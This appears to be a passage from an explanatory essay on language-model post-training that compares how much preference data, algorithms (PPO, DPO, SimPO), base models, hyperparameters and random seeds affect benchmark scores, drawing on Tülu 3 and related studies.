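Companies that sell training data say that tests and rubrics have added to the demand for rankings more than they have replaced it. *Feeding the machine* reports that AI developers still buy the older kinds of data. Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge, described the different forms of training as almost complementary, though he profits from selling data for all of them. Olmo 3's preference pairs involved no human rankings, which shows that a developer can train a model without them.

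Pairwise comparison also remains a way to evaluate finished models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models, uses it for writing tasks, where no test can decide which text is better. On 527 report-writing tasks in Chinese, DeepSeek-V4-Pro won 350 comparisons against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost 162 and tied 15. On 51 news reports it won 27 and lost 22, which is too close to show a real difference. The report also compares two search methods. On 196 easy factual questions, an agent that searched in several steps beat a simpler system 110 times, lost 43 times and tied 43 times.

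Rankings are now also used to train the models that write rubrics. In the research on web reports described above, human preference pairs were the main training signal for the rubric writer. For each pair, the model writes a rubric, and a judge uses it to score both reports. The model gets a higher reward if the report that people preferred scores higher. A rubric writer trained on a few rankings can then produce criteria for many new prompts. A person can read and correct those criteria, which is impossible with the score of an ordinary reward model.

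A rubric can still pass this test for the wrong reason. If people preferred the longer of two reports because it was more accurate, a rubric that rewards only length will rank the pair correctly. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to prevent this in conversations where a user needs emotional support. Its rubrics weight different kinds of support, and the researchers count how often the preferred response uses each kind. The rubric writer earns an extra reward for giving the most weight to the kind that appears most often, and for not ranking an absent kind above a present one. If the preferred response comforts the user three times, gives advice once and asks no questions, comfort should have the highest weight, and questions should not outweigh advice. The method assumes people preferred the response for the kind of support it used most, which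 the ranking alone cannot confirm.

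## How large the effect of data is next to algorithm, base model and chance

Most of the experiments described so far changed only the data, so they can show that data matters but not that it matters more than other factors. Testing Meta's claim of an "outsized influence" requires comparing the effect of data with the effects of the algorithm, its settings and the base model (the pretrained model that post-training starts from). The comparison must also account for chance, because repeating the same training gives a different score.

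### What a fair test needs

A fair test changes one factor at a time. If a developer introduces better rankings and a new algorithm together and the average score rises by 3 points, the rankings may have contributed all of the gain or none of it. Even separate tests may not give a single figure for each factor, because the effect of one can depend on another. In the delta learning experiments, the same chosen responses made a model much worse with SFT and slightly better with DPO.

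Each option also needs several runs, because results vary with the random seed, a number that fixes chance details such as the order of the training examples. Repeating a run with only the seed changed shows how large this variation is. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), it was roughly twice as large as the error bar that researchers usually quote, which reflects only the limited number of test questions.

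The number of runs needed for each option follows from a standard formula:

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds, and $\Delta$ is the true difference the developer wants to detect. The two $z$ values add up to 2.8 if the developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds in reinforcement learning. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per option, and a 2-point gain takes about 99.

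Scores can also change when a finished model repeats a test, because sampling is partly random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The variation was largest on two mathematics competitions with 30 and 40 questions, where one more correct answer adds about 3 points. Scores vary less on other tests. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a standard deviation of 1.48 points for GPQA, one of the noisier tests used for Olmo 3. Averaging ten runs would reduce that to about 0.5.

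Finally, developers should judge the result on tests they did not use to choose the data. If a developer tries 14 equally good datasets and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will on average be 1.7 standard deviations too high by chance. Lambert and colleagues set aside some tests and did not look at the scores on them while developing Tülu 3. However, the Tülu 3 comparisons below use the development tests, which they did use to choose their data.

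### Four factors varied separately

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison. It starts from the SFT version of the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, which averaged 56.8 across the paper's benchmarks, and varies the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used for PPO.

Training with DPO on 14 preference datasets gave averages between 51.5 and 61.0, compared with 56.8 before DPO. The best dataset, a version of UltraFeedback, raised the average by 4.2 points, and the worst lowered it by 5.3. With the data held fixed, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. Using different reward models for PPO gave averages between 61.6 and 62.8. Adding new prompts without labels had the smallest effect.

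Ivison and colleagues found a 9.5-point range across 14 datasets and a 0.7-point gap between two algorithms, PPO and DPO. Part of this difference is expected from comparing more datasets than algorithms, because the range of 14 random values is typically about three times the gap between two. Allowing for that, two of these datasets would typically differ by about 3 points, which is still about four times the gap between PPO and DPO.

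The datasets differed greatly in both size and quality, and some were poor enough to make the model worse. A developer choosing between two good datasets would have less to gain. The results support a more modest statement by Lambert, a co-author, in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that variants of an algorithm normally differ less than popular preference datasets do.

### Data and base model in Tülu 3

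Lambert and colleagues also published scores for SFT models trained on the older Tülu 2 dataset and the newer Tülu 3 dataset, at each of two model sizes, so we can estimate the effects of data and size separately. The last two columns average each effect over both values of the other factor.

| Benchmark | 8B, old data | 8B, new data | 70B, old data | 70B, new data | Effect of data | Effect of size |
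|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 61.8 | 62.1 | 76.0 | 79.4 | 2 | 16 |
| MATH | 14.0 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 53.7 | 19 | 21 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 42.3 | 72.8 | 57.7 | 82.1 | 27 | 12 |
| Safety tests | 70.7 | 93.1 | 68.8 | 94.4 | 24 | 0 |
| Average of 12 benchmarks | 48.3 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 72.6 | 10 | 14 |

Whether model size or SFT data matters more depends on the skill. The larger model is much better on knowledge, and neither SFT dataset greatly changes that. For safety, the data explains almost all of the difference, since a larger model has no particular tendency to refuse dangerous requests until someone trains it to. In mathematics the two factors matter about equally, and the 8B model trained on the new data nearly matched the 70B model trained on the old data.

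These estimates probably overstate the effect of the data. Lambert and colleagues built the new dataset by finding skills on which a model trained on the old one lagged and adding examples for those skills. Many of the benchmarks that guided this work are in the table. The comparison also mixes models that started from Llama 3.0 with models that started from Llama 3.1.

A base model's size is not its only important property. The researchers trained four base models on the full Tülu 3 SFT data:

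| Base model, highest MATH score first | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 56.4 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 91.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.4 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 76.2 |

Replacing Llama 3.1 8B with a slightly smaller model whose pretraining had included more mathematics raised the MATH score by 24.9 points, more than moving to the 70B Llama did. Removing all the mathematics examples from the SFT data lowered the 8B Llama's score by 8 points, from 31.5 to 23.5. Much of the apparent effect of the base model may therefore come from its pretraining data.

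### Preference mixes and random seeds

At the preference stage, the differences between datasets were much smaller. Lambert and colleagues tested 14 mixes of preference data at 8B, and the average scores ranged from 60.5 to 62.3. All the mixes came from the same team, and many shared the same main components. In a separate comparison, the final mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 at 70B. The researchers suspect that UltraFeedback helped the larger model less because weaker models had written most of the dataset's responses.

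To judge whether 1.7 or 1.8 points could be luck, it helps to know how much the score varies between seeds. Lambert and colleagues repeated the SFT stage with different seeds:

| Model | Average score for each seed | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 59.8, 59.8, 59.8, 59.9, 60.1 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| Tülu 3 70B SFT | 70.0, 71.8, 72.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

If DPO runs at 8B vary as little as these, the scores of 14 equally good mixes would span about 0.4 points by chance. The observed range was 1.7 points, about four times as wide, so some mixes were probably better than others, although the top few are too close to rank.

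By the formula above, detecting a difference of 1.7 points at 70B would take about ten runs of each mix. DPO training at that size took 19 hours on 64 GPUs, so the 20 runs would use about 24,000 GPU-hours, more than most developers would spend on choosing between two datasets.

The 70B standard deviation comes from only three runs, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Larger models are also not always less stable. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write code, also with three seeds, and found standard deviations of 0.5 points or less at 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion.

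Chance also affects which model a developer releases. Lambert and colleagues used the best single SFT run at each size, and at 70B that run scored 1.1 points above the average of the three runs. A reader who compared the released model with another team's typical run would mistake this luck for an effect of the data or the method.

### Settings can matter as much as data

While developing Tülu 3, the team compared algorithms by training an early SFT model on UltraFeedback. The team finally chose length-normalized DPO, the version described earlier.

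| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| Standard DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

The same algorithm on the same data produced both the best and the worst result, depending on how strongly it penalized change, how large its updates were and how long it trained. In two runs that differed only in the number of passes through the data, one pass gave 57.3 and three passes gave 53.4, which was below the starting point. Length-normalized DPO scored higher than standard DPO, but it was tried six times and standard DPO only once.

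The settings can determine which dataset looks better. Lambert and colleagues trained the 70B model on two preference mixes at more than one learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The earlier mix led by 72.7 to 71.1 at the higher rate, but the final mix led by 74.4 to 71.2 at the lower rate. The first gap could be due to chance, but a team that tested both mixes only at the higher rate would have kept the weaker one.

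Here are the differences side by side, in points on each experiment's own average:

| What changed | Where | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|
| SFT dataset, old or new | Tülu SFT, 8B and 70B | 11.8 and 9.0 |
| Model size, 8B or 70B | Tülu SFT, old and new data | 15.3 and 12.5 |
| Preference dataset, 14 public sets | Tülu 2 13B with DPO | 9.5 |
| Preference mix, 14 versions | Tülu 3 8B with DPO | 1.7 |
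| Settings, 6 versions | Early Tülu 3 with length-normalized DPO | 10.5 |
| Reward model | Tülu 2 13B with PPO | 1.2 |
| PPO or DPO | Tülu 2 13B | 0.7 |
| Chat template, 5 versions | Early Tülu 3 SFT | 1.4 |
| Random seed | Tülu 3 SFT, 8B and 70B | 0.3 and 2.6 |

(The chat template is the set of markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Changing it moved the average almost as much as changing the preference mix.)

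These numbers are only roughly comparable because they come from different benchmarks, base models and stages of training. A gain of 22 points on MATH alone, such as the one from moving to the 70B Llama, adds less than 2 points to an average of twelve tests. The ranges also depend on which options the researchers tried. Nobody would use some of the settings after seeing the results, while the 14 Tülu 3 mixes were all serious candidates. A developer can usually fix a bad setting in a few runs, but getting better data or a larger base model may take months.

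### PPO or DPO

The Llama team preferred DPO to PPO but gave no scores for the comparison. Ivison and colleagues found PPO slightly better. PPO is also ahead in their scores for Llama 3, although they write in one sentence that DPO won. In Tülu 3, PPO did slightly worse than DPO.

The gap between PPO and DPO in the open experiments is small enough that tuning could reverse it. Lambert and colleagues trained PPO's reward model only once, without trying to improve it. They expected more tuning might raise PPO's score, but PPO already took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one. PPO therefore used about 14 times as much machine time. The Llama team's DPO may also have had an advantage over DPO in simpler experiments, because fresh comparisons in each round gave it some of the on-policy data that PPO generates itself.

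Li (2026) made a much larger comparison of algorithms in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, with about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All the runs used the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. SGRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with others to the same question, and KTO trains on single responses marked good or bad.

| Method | GSM8K, 1.5B model | MATH, 1.5B model | GSM8K, 7B model |
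|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2 | – | 75.8 |
| SGRPO | 58.0 | 26.6 | – |
| SFT | 54.4 | 27.0 | 76.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 26.6 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 26.5 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 26.7 | 85.8 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, the choice of algorithm made a difference of 19.3 points on GSM8K, far more than in the other studies. But the ranking reversed at 7 billion parameters, where SimPO went from worst to best. Most researchers can only afford experiments on small models, which may therefore lead them to choose the wrong algorithm for a larger one.

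Li concludes that model size changes scores by about 50 points, the broad type of training by about 10 and the exact loss function by about 1. The ranking omits data because the study did not deliberately vary it. However, SFT used the reference answers, while DPO and similar methods used pairs of the model's own responses, so the gap between SFT and DPO partly reflects different data.

The claim about loss functions is also stronger than the evidence. Li trained 20 variants of DPO with five seeds each, and none was significantly better than the standard version. ORPO, which combines SFT with preference training, scored 4.1 points higher but missed the strict significance threshold that so many comparisons require. Li states that five seeds were enough to detect a difference of 1 point. But scores for standard DPO had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so five seeds could reliably detect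 only differences of about 5.5 points or more.

Li also found a software fault that could affect other studies. The seed never reached the part of the program that shuffles the data, so DPO on the 1.5B model scored exactly 51.18% with three seeds. After Li fixed the fault, the average was 49.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Li repeated the 1.5B experiments and some of the 3B ones, but not the 7B ones, where the ranking reversed, so each 7B score still amounts to a single run.

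### Results that depend on the yardstick

On MATH, a harder test, the five methods in Li's comparison scored within 0.54 points of each other. On three tests of general reasoning they scored within 0.47 points of each other, and none differed from the untrained model by more than 0.3 points. The choice of algorithm therefore appears to matter a great deal on GSM8K but hardly at all on the other tests.

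Formatting is part of the explanation. The GSM8K scores above count an answer only if the model writes it in the expected format. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% under this rule but 62.9% under more flexible marking, so much of its apparent weakness was in formatting rather than mathematics. At 7B, flexible marking would raise the SFT model's score by 3.9 points to 80.3 and lower SimPO's by 4.9 points to 80.9, reducing SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to 0.6.

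The wording of a test's prompt can have an even larger effect. On a set of mathematics questions from DeepMind, Lambert and colleagues compared a prompt built around worked examples with one that explained the task and asked for reasoning. With the worked examples, an older Tülu model scored 21.7 and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 21.2. With the other prompt, the Tülu model scored 13.6 and Qwen scored 54.7.

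For preference data, the most common split is between chat ratings and everything else. Ivison and colleagues found that good preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points, while factual knowledge stayed within 1 point whichever dataset they used. The largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, shows the same split within one training run:

| Stage | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | MATH | PopQA (facts) | Average of 10 benchmarks |
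|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 30.4 | 63.4 | 55.7 | 77.5 |
| After DPO | 49.8 | 59.9 | 55.4 | 79.6 |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 51.4 | 67.3 | 55.5 | 80.7 |

DPO raised the chat score, AlpacaEval, by 19.4 points, while the mathematics score fell by 3.5. The average across all ten benchmarks rose by about 2 points, and AlpacaEval accounts for nine-tenths of that. The other nine benchmarks rose by an average of only 0.3 points.

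The chat gain may be real, but GPT-4o labelled most of Tülu 3's preference pairs, and AlpacaEval uses another GPT-4 model as its judge. If both models favour the same kinds of answers, training on GPT-4o's labels will raise AlpacaEval scores whether or not users think the answers are better.

Data that helps under one algorithm may not help under another. In the UltraMix experiments, Djuhera and colleagues used only DPO to keep the datasets comparable, and they caution that methods for selecting SFT data may not work for preference data.

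### What developers' reports cannot show

The Llama team changed its comparisons, prompts, SFT examples and reward model together from round to round, so even a complete record of scores after each round would not show how much the comparisons contributed to the final model.

Developers also usually publish only the changes they kept. Suppose a company tries 20 changes to its data, none of which has any real effect. If each has a 5% chance of looking like a significant improvement, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If the company reports only that one, readers will see a successful experiment in data curation. Lambert and colleagues are unusually open about ideas that didn't work, but even their published table contains only some of the preference mixes they tried.

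Outside researchers could settle many of these questions by repeating the training with one factor changed. They can do this for Tülu 3 because its data, code and intermediate models are public. For Llama 3, they can download the base and finished models but not the human rankings, so they can't undo the reviewers' corrections to the labels or train the same model with PPO on the same comparisons.

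Unreported failures matter most for claims about quality. A company that paid for several rounds of checks and saw no improvement would have little reason to announce it, so enthusiastic reports from companies that did see improvement are weak evidence of how often such checks help.
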